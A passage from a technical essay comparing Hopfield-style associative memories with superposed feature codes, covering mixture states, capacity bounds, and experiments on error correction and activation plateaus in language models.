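Most real inputs contain several features at once, so a feature layer needs to be able to output more than one. But in a Hopfield network, a state that combines several stored patterns is usually a retrieval error. The standard example is the three-pattern mixture, in which each unit takes the majority value among patterns 1, 2 and 3.

Each pattern matches the majority value at a given unit with probability 3/4, so the mixture has an overlap of 1/2 with each of the three patterns. Apart from crosstalk, the input to a unit is half the sum of the three patterns' values there. That sum is ±3 or ±1, and its sign is the majority value. Every unit therefore has the same sign as its input, which makes the mixture an attractor. The energy is −(N/2) Σ_μ m_μ² plus a constant, where m_μ is the overlap with pattern μ. The sum of squares is 3/4 for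 the mixture and 1 for a stored pattern, so the mixture has higher energy.

With two patterns, the sum is zero at about half of the units, and nothing keeps those units in a fixed state. More generally, mixtures of an even number of patterns are unstable in the Hopfield model, while mixtures of an odd number can be stable under some conditions. This result comes from Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky's 1985 analysis, which Roudi and Treves (2003) summarise in *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*.

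Those conditions concern the noise in the updates and the load. The noise is measured by a temperature T, and at T = 0 every unit follows the sign of its input. At low load, single patterns remain attractors up to T = 1, but the three-pattern mixture is stable only below about T = 0.46. This limit follows from setting three overlaps equal in the equilibrium equations of *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* and checking when the solution is a minimum. The load matters because three quarters of the units in the mixture have a signal of only 0.5. With ten patterns in 1000 units, crosstalk almost never outweighs that signal. With 50 patterns, about eight units would flip on average at the first update, compared with fewer than 0.004 for a stored pattern.

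*Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) counts the candidates for such states by taking every choice of three patterns, each with its original or reversed signs. For 50 patterns, this gives 156,800 possible three-pattern mixtures.

The mixture counts as spurious because the task was to return one stored pattern. But its dot products with the stored patterns are about 0.5 for patterns 1, 2 and 3 and close to zero for the others, so anyone who has the list of patterns can identify all three components by reading the state as they would read a feature layer. Under the criterion for features, the same vector would be a fairly good representation of three active items.

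Repeated updates often destroy such combinations. *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) studies a network whose units are vectors instead of single signs. When the network started at or near a mixture of three patterns, a single update drew the state towards the mixture, but further updates always took it to one of the three patterns.

### Memories that recall several patterns at once

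Some associative memories are designed to recall several patterns at once. In *Multitasking associative networks*, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2011) store patterns in which some entries are blank (0 instead of +1 or −1). Recalling one of these patterns leaves the units at its blank entries free for other patterns.

*Serial vs parallel recall in the Blume-Every-Griffiths neural networks* (Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with two patterns, one blank in the second half of the network and the other blank in the first half. If the network recalls only one pattern, the units in that pattern's blank half are random. Its overlap is 1/2, the other pattern's is about 0, and the energy is −N/8. If the network recalls both, both overlaps are 1/2 and the energy falls to −N/4. In an ordinary Hopfield network, by contrast, the three-pattern mixture has higher energy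 than its component patterns.

With random blanks the patterns are not so neatly separated. If a fraction a of the entries in each pattern is non-blank, one pattern takes all the units it needs and the next uses whatever is left. At zero noise, the overlaps form the series

a, a(1 − a), a(1 − a)², …

For a = 0.6 this gives 0.6, 0.24, 0.096 and so on. In a network of 1000 units, the series falls below the contribution of a single unit after about seven patterns. Recall is therefore very uneven. The network returns the first pattern exactly, but the second is correct at only about 70% of its non-blank units, because 40% are free to align with it and the other 60% match it by chance half of the time.

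This arrangement holds only while the first overlap exceeds the sum of all the others, which requires a to be above roughly one half when there are many patterns. With more blanks, Agliari and colleagues find a state in which the network partly recalls every pattern but none exactly, which they class as spurious. When the patterns are almost entirely blank, they hardly compete for units and the network can recall nearly all of them together. Sollich, Tantari and colleagues (2014) report in *Extensive load in multitasking associative networks* that removing connections at random does not produce this simultaneous recall and only weakens the recall of one pattern at a time.

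An attractor in these networks can hold several items, so the number of items does not distinguish memories from feature codes. The networks differ from a feature layer in how they come to hold those items. In the simulations of *Parallel Learning by Multitasking Neural Networks* (2023), the network started exactly in one pattern and then added others that were not in the cue, because filling the free units lowers the energy. A feature layer that did this would report features absent from its input, such as a cat when the picture shows only a dog.

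Whether the network recalls one pattern or several also depends on more than the stored patterns. Albanese and colleagues also study units that can take the value 0, with an extra energy term that favors states that are active and silent in the same places as a pattern. In simulations with five patterns and a = 0.6, strengthening this term reduced the number of recalled patterns until only one was left.

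### ReLU units with repeated updates

Roudi and Treves analysed recurrent networks of ReLU units. If the ReLU were what distinguishes a feature code from a memory, these networks should behave like feature codes. The units are "threshold-linear", meaning the output is zero below a threshold and increases linearly with the input above it. This is a ReLU with a bias and a gain. The weights come from a Hebbian rule, and a separate term regulates the total activity. The pentagon with repeated write-backs had no such term.

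These networks do have attractors and are even more selective than the original Hopfield network. Mixtures of two or three patterns were stable only in networks that stored binary patterns, and only over a limited range of loads and activity levels. The researchers found no stable mixtures when the patterns had three levels of activity or levels drawn from an exponential distribution. In one simulation, a network of 10,000 units stored four patterns and started with some overlap with three of them. With binary patterns it usually kept all three overlaps, but with three-level patterns it always ended in a single pattern.

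A network with graded units can thus still recall one fixed item. A stored pattern may have one unit firing strongly and another weakly, but those levels are the same whatever the cue. A feature's strength, by contrast, varies with the input and is part of the information the input carries.

### Repeated updates that settle on combinations

Sparse solvers provide the opposite test. They make repeated passes, as a Hopfield network does, but they return a combination of features. Shi and colleagues treat them as a separate class from readouts that apply one matrix and a fixed nonlinear function. A simple solver starts with all its estimated strengths f at zero and repeats

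f ← ReLU( f + Wᵀ(h − Wf) − λ )

where λ is a small penalty that favours explanations with little total activity. The expression h − Wf is the part of the hidden vector that the current estimate fails to explain. On the first pass f is zero, so the result is ReLU(Wᵀh − λ), which is exactly the toy model's readout with a bias of −λ on every feature.

For the three directions 120° apart, with features 1 and 2 active at strength 1 and λ small enough to ignore, the solver's first pass gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same shrunken answer as before. The next passes raise the two active strengths to 0.75, then 0.875, and by the tenth pass they are above 0.999, while feature 3 stays at zero. (Codes with many more features than dimensions need smaller steps to avoid overshooting.) The solver succeeds because each pass calculates the crosstalk implied by the current estimate and subtracts it. It still returns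 zeros when all three features are equally active, because the hidden vector is then zero.

The solver also uses its input differently from a Hopfield network. In a Hopfield network, the cue only sets the starting state, so the final state depends on where the network started. The solver uses h at every step. In this example, it reaches the same answer from a starting guess of 2, 2 and 1 as from zero, because the penalty gradually removes the amount common to all three strengths. The answer changes only if h changes. If the true strengths are 1 and 0.6, the solver settles at about 1 and 0.6 instead of moving to a stored alternative.

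### Why the set of possible answers matters most

| System | Nonlinear function | Passes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | Sign | Many | One stored pattern, or sometimes a mixture |
| Hopfield network with blank entries | Sign | Many | One pattern in full and parts of others |
| Threshold-linear network | ReLU | Many | Nearly always one stored pattern |
| Toy model | ReLU | One | Any set of strengths, with crosstalk on the active ones |
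| Sparse solver | ReLU | Many | A combination of a few features, at any strengths |

The ReLU cannot be the essential difference, because threshold-linear networks use it and still settle into stored patterns. Repetition is a stronger candidate, since attractors and basins are defined by repeated updates, but it does not fully explain the difference either. The sparse solver repeats its updates without restoring a stored item, and a single update of the Hopfield network repaired almost all of the damage in a cue with 10% of its units flipped. Repetition lets a memory repair more damage and keeps the result in place, but it does not determine what counts as damage.

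How much error settling can remove depends on the set of states the system returns to. The stored patterns in an associative memory are isolated points, so any small departure from one is an error, and a suitable network can remove all of it. The valid states of a feature code form continuous families, because each active feature may have any strength. A disturbance that looks like a change of strength leads to another valid state, so it can't be recognized as an error from the code alone.

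Even so, a feature code can allow much of an error to be corrected. Suppose ten features are active in 1000 dimensions and a random disturbance is added to h. On average, only 10/1000 of the disturbance's squared length, or 1%, lies in the space spanned by the ten active directions. A sparse solver that has identified those ten features can remove the other 99%, and the remaining 1% slightly changes the strengths it recovers. If each feature were either absent or present at strength 1, the last 1% could be corrected too, and a single pass through a step function would usually be enough.

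The weights alone do not always determine this set. Kang and Toyoizumi (2023), in *A Hopfield-like network with complementary encodings of memories*, store each memory in two forms, a sparse pattern for the individual example and a dense pattern that resembles the dense patterns of other examples of the same concept. With a high activity threshold, the network returns the sparse example. With a low threshold and enough stored examples, the same weights return a dense pattern for the whole concept, even though that pattern was never stored directly. To decide whether a layer of features corrects errors as a memory does, a researcher therefore has to find out which activations the rest of the network treats as equivalent. Knowing the number of features or that the layer has a ReLU is not enough.

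## Do trained networks correct errors in their features?

The toy model uses its features only once, so there is little need to correct errors in them. A language model has dozens of layers, and each layer computes new features from earlier ones, including their crosstalk. Such a network may have to correct its features along the way, which would make it more like an associative memory than the toy model is. Since 2024, researchers have been perturbing the activations of language models to look for signs of such correction.

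### Why computing needs correction and storing does not

Elhage and colleagues suspected that real networks compute in superposition as well as store features in it. Suppose a network does this with features that are either 0 or 1. The first layer has an error of 0.05 on each feature, and every later layer triples the error it receives. The error grows to 0.15, then 0.45, then 1.35, so after three of these layers a present feature can't be told from an absent one. If the network cut the error to a tenth after each tripling, the error would fall from 0.15 to 0.015 at the first of these layers and from 0.045 to 0.0045 at the second. In practice each layer also adds crosstalk, so the error would level off above zero.

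In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) design a network of this kind. Its features are also 0 or 1, but it must meet a stricter standard than the toy model. For each feature, the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed vector must be within ε of the feature's true value on every input, whereas the toy model only has to keep its average error low.

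The computing layers in Hänni and colleagues' design find the AND of every pair of features. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), but with one neuron per pair, 10,000 features would need about 50 million neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, they average all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Some of these neurons will respond wrongly because another active feature is also in their subset. When few features are active, this affects only a small share of the neurons, so the average stays close to the right answer.

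The correction layers then round each feature towards 0 or 1. For a single feature x, two ReLUs are enough:

3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

This turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1, so it corrects present features as well as absent ones, which the toy model's single ReLU cannot do. But a layer has too few neurons to give each feature two of its own. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the construction allows a layer of 10,000 neurons to carry about a million features, so the features have to share neurons during correction too.

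Hänni and colleagues state the result for one correction layer as a lemma and refer to an appendix for its proof. If the incoming interference is small enough, the layer returns the same features with the interference divided by a large factor, except with negligible probability. In the main text, they only sketch the argument for the whole network, which alternates computing and correction layers. They argue that the error could grow exponentially with depth without correction, and that a correction layer after each computing layer prevents this. The results are asymptotic, so they give no guarantee for a network of any particular size.

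The theorem shows that a network with correction layers can run a deep computation in superposition, but not that such layers are necessary. Hänni and colleagues also describe a single layer that computes a whole circuit without correction, although its width must grow exponentially with the circuit's depth. A language model that runs only short computations in superposition might not need correction.

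If a network did contain such layers, it would correct errors much as a Hopfield network does, because its valid states would be isolated points. With 10,000 features and ten active, there are about 3 × 10³³ valid states. The network wouldn't have to store each one separately, since any sparse combination of clean features is valid. The states are isolated because the construction doesn't let features vary in strength, and Hänni and colleagues list this restriction to binary features among its limitations.

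There is some evidence that training finds similar codes. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) analyzes a small trained network that applies a ReLU to each of its input features, and finds that the network spreads each feature over a sparse set of neurons, much as in Hänni and colleagues' design. The match is loose because the trained network computes continuous values. The result also doesn't show whether a deeper network would learn anything like a correction layer.

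### Stable regions in language models

If a network corrects small errors, small disturbances should have little effect on its output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tested this in GPT-2, an early language model, by disturbing the residual stream, the vector that each Transformer layer reads from and adds its output to. They found that real activations lie at the centre of a plateau, where a disturbance changes the output less than expected. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel also found that disturbances towards another real activation changed the output more than random ones did. In a later edit, Heimersheim wrote that baseline effects might explain much of this second result.

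Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped the plateaus in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". They moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in small steps, and measured how much the output had changed at each step. The output hardly changed at first, jumped in the middle, and then hardly changed again. They call the flat parts stable regions.

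The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines, so training produces the regions. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, with Gemma as a notable exception.

Stable regions resemble basins of attraction, but a second result suggests that they aren't basins around single stored states. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output moved in nearly a straight line from one end to the other. Janiak and colleagues conclude that both activations probably lie in the same stable region. Recall in a Hopfield network would erase the difference between two cues in the same basin, but here the difference between mist and dust still reached the output. The curves show distance only as a fraction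 of the total change, so that difference may have been small.

### Pure feature directions and mixtures

A plateau by itself need not have anything to do with features. If the network specifically corrects errors in superposed features, it should also react more readily to a real feature than to other disturbances of the same size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026).

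The researchers gave a model 30 short passages of five tokens each and took the residual-stream activation at the last token after an early layer, usually layer 2. They rotated this vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length, put it back and ran the remaining layers. They measured the response as the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed residual streams at the second-to-last layer. It stayed low for small angles and then climbed. For each pair of directions, they set a threshold at half the lower of the two maximum responses and recorded the angle at which the median response over the 30 passages crossed it.

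Nobody knows the true features of these models, so the researchers tested candidates, mainly 33 contrastive directions. Each direction was the average difference in activation between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The directions covered 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The researchers discarded pairs that overlapped too much, which left 318. For each pair, they compared the two pure directions with a range of their mixtures.

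Suppose two directions each break the plateau at a disturbance of size 1. An even mixture of size 1 has a component of only 0.71 along each of them. If the network responds only to total size, the mixture also breaks the plateau at 1. If it has a separate threshold for each feature, the mixture must reach 1.41 before either component gets to 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the range between these extremes by an exponent p:

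(x/r_1)^p + (y/r_2)^p = 1

Here x and y are the components of a mixture that just breaks the plateau, and r_1 and r_2 are the sizes needed to break it along each pure direction. The curve is an ellipse for p = 2 and approaches a rectangle as p grows. An even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a disturbance along a pure direction to break the plateau. The two sizes are equal for p = 2, and the mixture must be 5% larger for p = 2.3 and 12% larger for p = 3.

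Superposition should require p above 2. In the model behind the curve, the response to a disturbance v depends on the sum over all features of w_i |f_i · v|^p, where f_i is a feature direction and w_i is its weight. With p = 2, this sum is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, where A is an m × m matrix and m is the number of dimensions. Such a form has only m perpendicular axes, so it cannot single out more than m directions.

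The three features at 120° in two dimensions show the problem. With equal weights, the squared dot products add up to 3/2 for every unit vector, so no direction stands out. Doubling the weight of feature 3 raises its response to 2.5 and the other two to 1.75. But a direction 30° from feature 3, where there is no feature, has a response of 2.25, which is higher than the response at two of the three features. An exponent above 2 gives one large overlap more weight than many small ones, which in a high-dimensional space can make every feature direction stand out at once.

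The fitted exponents for Gemma-2-9B were as follows.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 |

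The first three types are candidate features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, and MELBO searches for directions that strongly change later activations. The other three types are controls. The random differences are the most demanding control. The researchers built them like the contrastive directions but paired the prompts at random, so they have the overall statistics of real activations and lack only a shared concept.

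The contrastive result also held in five models from other families: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all models and all changes to the layers, thresholds, distance measures and source texts. When the researchers gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

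To test the method on known features, they used a small denoising network with 1,024 neurons and 4,096 to 16,384 binary features. The true directions gave an exponent p between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the language models. The contrastive directions are surely imperfect too, so the true exponent in language models may be higher than the measured one. But the small network has fixed random connections and an unusual activation function, and the researchers tuned only a few overall settings. The test shows that the method can detect correction in a network designed to do it, but not that training produces correction.

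### How much the exponent proves

The difference between candidates and controls is consistent but small. At the median p of 2.30, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to break the plateau. If the thresholds were completely separate, it would have to be 41% larger.

The fit may understate the effect because it treats the contributions of features outside the pair as negligible. Each contribution is tiny, since those features' directions are nearly at right angles to the disturbance, but there may be thousands of them. With 16,000 equally weighted features in random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the fit would give an exponent of 2.3 when the true value is about 2.5.

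Another possible bias goes the other way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the mixing angle only from 0° to 90°, a quarter of the plane. In units where each pure direction breaks the plateau at 1, a purely quadratic response can give a tilted ellipse that lies outside the unit circle in that quarter and inside it in the next. For example, the ellipse x² + y² − 0.18xy = 1 would give a fitted p of about 2.3. If the tilts were random, they would push some pairs above 2 and others below it and leave the median near 2, so they are an unlikely explanation for a median of 2.30 over 318 pairs. Repeating the measurement with one direction of each pair reversed would rule them out.

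A high exponent p isn't enough to identify a feature either. In their post about the paper, the researchers say they had hoped to find features by searching for directions with a high p. Early results suggested that p above 2 is necessary but not sufficient, because the search also found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

The experiments give fairly good evidence that language models are more sensitive to some meaningful directions than to mixtures of them, as feature-specific correction predicts. But any network with a separate threshold for each important property would also need a larger disturbance before it reacted to a mixture, whether or not it removed the disturbance.

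### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

Attention, as mentioned earlier, has the same formula as one step of a modern Hopfield network. Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, show the match from the network's update rule. If the stored patterns are the columns of a matrix X and the current state is ξ, the update is

ξ ← X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

where β controls how strongly the best match dominates. *Attractor Memory for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) sets out the substitutions. The keys take the place of the stored patterns and the query takes the place of the state. Setting β to one over the square root of the key dimension, and multiplying the result by a value matrix, gives standard attention.

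A single update can correct most of an error. The linear memory from the first section stored (1, 1) and (1, −1) under two keys at right angles, and returned (1.0, 0.8) instead of (1, 1) for the damaged key (0.9, 0.1). Weighting the two values by a softmax with β = 8 gives (1.0, 0.997). With β = 1 the result is (1.0, 0.38), which is worse than the linear memory's. *Hopular* (2022), which applies these networks to tables of data, restates the general result that one update is typically enough if the patterns are well separated.

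Attention retrieves keys and values from the current text, so the stored patterns change with every prompt. It also adds its output to the existing state of the residual stream, while a Hopfield update replaces the old state. Correcting errors in a query is therefore different from correcting errors in the features in the stream.

The plateaus appear to come from the MLP blocks (the feed-forward parts of each layer) rather than from attention. In *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved activations in GPT-2 Large from their values on one prompt to their values on another, while holding the output of either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks fixed. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also became flatter with each successive layer, which is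 consistent with the MLPs correcting errors gradually.

An MLP can also resemble an associative memory, but unlike the ReLU memory described earlier, it uses separate weights for reading and writing, and these weights differ between layers. The energy argument for Hopfield networks therefore does not guarantee that a sequence of MLPs will settle into a stable state.

### Return to a stored state, or insensitivity?

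A plateau could arise because later layers remove the disturbance or because they don't react to it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a disturbance that no layer reads stays there at its original size until the end. To remove it, some layer has to write its negative.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a learned robustness unrelated to error correction. They also suggest that real activations may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that the network may move disturbed activations back to it without treating individual feature directions specially. That would be a kind of correction, but it would return activations to a continuous set, as the sparse solver does, rather than to one of a list of stored states.

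Shinkle and Heimersheim come closest to observing a return. In their experiments, the intermediate points started out evenly spaced between the two prompts, and later layers moved them towards one end or the other, as measured by relative distance. This is the distance to prompt A divided by the sum of the distances to A and B, so it can fall even when a point moves away from A. For example, a point 1 unit from A and 9 from B has a relative distance of 0.1. If later layers drive the two prompts apart, so that the point is 3 units from A and 97 from B, its relative distance falls to 0.03, although it is now three times as far from A.

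Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of seven major open-source models. This shows that the stream allows cancellation, but not that the cancelled part was crosstalk, since a layer could also be undoing useful but excessive output from the layer before.

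To settle the question, a researcher would disturb one activation in many different ways and record the difference from the undisturbed run after every layer. They would then compare the absolute size of that difference with its size at the start. They would also need readouts for candidate features at each layer, because a layer may move information into new directions as part of its normal computation. Three kinds of disturbance would then distinguish the possibilities.

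| What the later layers do | Small random disturbance | Changed strength of a present feature | New combination of clean features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a stored state | Disappears | Returns to its stored value | Changes into a stored combination |
| Correct features | Disappears | Persists, unless features are binary | Persists |
| Fail to react | Persists in the stream | Persists | Persists |

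An experiment on GPT-2 is relevant to the last column. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by combining directions from a sparse autoencoder (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*). These activations did not have plateaus around them like those around real activations. They should have had them if the directions were the network's features and every plausible combination were a valid state. Either the autoencoder's directions are poor approximations of the features, or the plateaus depend on some property of real activations that a sum of separate features lacks.

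## How the weights are set: Hebbian sums and gradient descent

A Hopfield network gets its weights from a formula, the Hebbian rule, while the toy model gets them from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce an error. The two methods also differ in what they set. An associative memory's patterns are given in advance, so its rule sets only the connections between units, whereas gradient descent in the toy model also sets the directions that represent features. Some well-known weaknesses of Hopfield networks come from the Hebbian rule alone, and a better rule removes them even with the same patterns.

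### Removing the crosstalk

A Hebbian weight grows by the product of the values of the two units it connects each time a new pattern is stored. The rule is local, meaning it uses only those two values, so neuroscientists find it more plausible than rules that need information from the whole network. But it doesn't account for the overlaps between patterns, which cause the crosstalk.

The pseudoinverse rule corrects for these overlaps. Let C be the matrix of overlaps between the stored patterns, C_μν = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_μi ξ_νi, and let C⁻¹ be its inverse. The weights are

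J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μν ξ_μi (C⁻¹)_μν ξ_νj

If the patterns are orthogonal, C is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the Hebbian rule. If they overlap, multiplying J by a stored pattern first produces a column of C, which C⁻¹ then cancels, so the result is exactly the stored pattern, with no crosstalk. Hopfield networks leave out each unit's weight to itself, so the input to unit i is (1 − J_ii) times the correct value, which still has the right sign.

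The two six-unit patterns in the first worked example have an overlap of 1/3. With the network in pattern A, the Hebbian weights give inputs of size 1 at the four units where A and B agree, and 1/3 at the two units where they differ. The pseudoinverse weights raise the smaller inputs to 1/2 and lower the larger ones to 3/4.

The same thing happens in a large network. A unit's margin is its input, counted as positive if it has the correct sign and negative otherwise, divided by the length of the unit's weight vector. It measures how large a random disturbance the unit can withstand. In the earlier example with 100 random patterns in 1000 units, Hebbian margins average 3.16 with a standard deviation of 1, so a unit occasionally has a negative margin and flips. Pseudoinverse margins are slightly lower on average, but nearly all are close to 3.0 and no unit has the wrong sign.

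C has an inverse only if the patterns are linearly independent, which random patterns almost always are up to P = N and cannot be beyond it. Schönsberg, Roudi and Treves (2020), in *Efficiency of Local Learning Rules in Threshold-Linear Associative Networks*, note the corresponding fact that N² independent linear equations in N² unknown weights always have a solution. The drawback of the pseudoinverse rule is that it isn't local. Each weight depends on every pattern at every unit, and storing one more pattern can change all of the weights.

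### The best possible weights

In 1988 the physicist Elisabeth Gardner asked how many patterns a network could hold with the best possible weights, whatever rule produced them. She considered all weights of a fixed overall size and calculated what fraction of them would keep every pattern stable. *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) applies the same method to two-layer networks and calls this fraction the Gardner volume. Each pattern requires each unit's weighted input to have the correct sign, so the volume shrinks as patterns are added. Capacity is the load at which the volume reaches zero, which is 2 for dense random patterns.

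A counting argument gives the same number. A unit with two weights can be drawn as a point in a plane. Each pattern defines a line through the origin, and the unit outputs +1 for that pattern if its point is on one side of the line and −1 if it is on the other. Four patterns give four lines, which divide the plane into eight sectors, so the unit can produce only half of the 16 possible lists of four outputs.

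A unit with N weights can produce exactly half of the possible lists for 2N patterns. When N is large, this fraction drops sharply around 2N patterns. With 1,000 weights, a unit can produce about 99% of the possible lists for 1,900 patterns, but only about 1.5% for 2,100.

| Weights | Highest load for dense random patterns | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | About 0.14 | Recall with about 1.5% of units wrong |
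| Pseudoinverse | 1 | Every pattern exactly stable |
| Best possible | 2 | Every pattern exactly stable |

The Hebbian limit is about 14 times lower than Gardner's, even though the Hebbian criterion allows some errors. Recall also fails abruptly at the Hebbian limit. Schönsberg and colleagues note that the share of wrong units jumps from about 1.5% just below the limit to 50%, which is chance level, just above it.

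Gardner's calculation shows that good weights exist, but not how to find them, a point Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan make about the method in general. Training procedures for networks of simple binary units can approach the limit by repeatedly comparing each unit's output with the desired one and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. Associative memories can therefore also learn from errors, so error-driven training does not distinguish a feature code from a memory.

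### What the extra capacity is worth

A load of 2 is less useful than it sounds, because the criterion requires only that each pattern stay put once the network is in it. A memory also has to repair damaged cues, and for that its units need positive margins. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan give Gardner's formula for the highest load at which every unit can have a margin of at least κ:

highest load = 1 / ∫ (κ + z)² φ(z) dz, with the integral running from −κ to infinity

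Here φ is the standard Gaussian density. With pseudoinverse weights, every margin is close to √((1 − P/N)/(P/N)), so a margin of κ allows a load of 1/(1 + κ²). The table compares the two.

| Required margin | Pseudoinverse load | Best possible load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The advantage of the best possible weights over the pseudoinverse rule almost disappears once the required margin reaches 1. The pseudoinverse rule gives every unit the same margin, while Gardner's condition allows some units to exceed the required margin. When the required margin is large, hardly any unit exceeds it, so the two solutions are nearly the same.

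Suppose 10% of the cue's units are flipped. With a margin of 1, one update leaves about 9% of the units wrong. With a margin of 2, it leaves about 0.4% wrong, but the load can be no more than 0.2. A Hebbian network also leaves about 0.4% wrong after one update at a load of about 0.09. So if the memory has to correct errors like these, ideal weights allow only about 2 times the load of Hebbian weights, rather than 14 times.

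### Sparse and graded patterns

The Hebbian rule also comes much closer to Gardner's limit when few units are active in each pattern. Schönsberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the capacity of Hebbian binary networks approached this limit only as the active fraction became very small. Sparse patterns have high capacity under both rules, so the improvement here is in the ratio between the two capacities. With dense patterns, a Hebbian network in which each unit has only a few of the possible connections still falls short of the limit by a factor of about three.

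Schönsberg and colleagues extended Gardner's calculation to threshold-linear units, which apply a ReLU with an adjustable gain. The weights must give each active unit exactly the input it needs to fire at its stored level, but they only have to keep a silent unit's input below its threshold. The exact requirement constrains the weights much more than the upper limit does. At very high gain, their formula gives a capacity of 1 if every unit is active in every pattern, and about 1.44 if half of the units are silent.

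For patterns with several levels of activity, Hebbian learning can even exceed the Gardner limit, because the two figures use different criteria. Gardner's calculation requires the network to reproduce every level exactly. Near its capacity, the Hebbian network instead returns a sparser version of the stored pattern, in which many units with intermediate levels have fallen silent. Compared at the sparsity of the retrieved pattern, the Gardner limit is again higher in all three distributions studied.

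The researchers also applied both calculations to nine published distributions of activity from neurons in the visual cortex. Hebbian learning reached roughly 50% to 80% of the Gardner capacity, and the retrieved patterns tended to be two to three times sparser than the stored ones. They suggest that in extreme cases the retrieved pattern may be better understood as a pointer to a memory than as the memory itself. The common view that Hebbian storage is very inefficient is therefore accurate for dense binary patterns, but much less accurate for sparse or graded ones.

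### Choosing the directions

Unlike a memory's patterns, the feature directions in the toy model can move apart during training, although only up to a limit.

The limit is the lower bound mentioned earlier, n(n − m)/m, on the total squared overlap of n unit directions in m dimensions. Shi and colleagues derive it from WᵀW, the n × n matrix of dot products between the directions:

1. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues of the matrix add up to n.
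2. The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m of these eigenvalues are nonzero.
3. The squares of m numbers with a fixed sum n add up to at least n²/m, and reach this minimum when all the numbers equal n/m.
4. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves at least n²/m − n, which is n(n − m)/m.

For three directions 120° apart in a plane, the nonzero eigenvalues are 3/2 and 3/2. Their squares add up to 4.5, and subtracting 3 leaves 1.5. Counting directly also gives 1.5, since each of the six ordered pairs has a squared overlap of 1/4. A set of directions that meets the bound is a tight frame, which means it covers all m dimensions evenly.

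Meeting the bound does not guarantee a good code. The next table shows three ways to place four features in two dimensions. All three are tight frames with a total squared overlap of 4. The readouts use a ReLU and no bias, with only feature 1 active, at strength 1.

| Arrangement | Readouts 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Two antipodal pairs at right angles | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Directions at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | 1, 0.71, 0, 0 |
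| Two pairs of identical directions | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

In the last code, features 1 and 2 can't be told apart. The antipodal code works because its overlaps are negative and the ReLU removes them. Squaring an overlap discards its sign, but the toy model's training objective depends on the sign, so training produces arrangements like the antipodal code.

### The arrangements that training finds

Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature takes up. For feature i, they defined

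D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D_i = 1, a whole dimension of its own. In an antipodal pair each feature has 1/2, in a triangle 2/3, in a tetrahedron 3/4 and in a pentagon 2/5. Trained models often divided their features into several such groups, with each group at right angles to the others, so that features interfered only within their own group.

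These values can add up to at most m. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how close trained toy models come to this limit. They trained models on 1,024 equally important features, using 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99, with two runs for each combination. In all 3,200 runs, the total was close to m.

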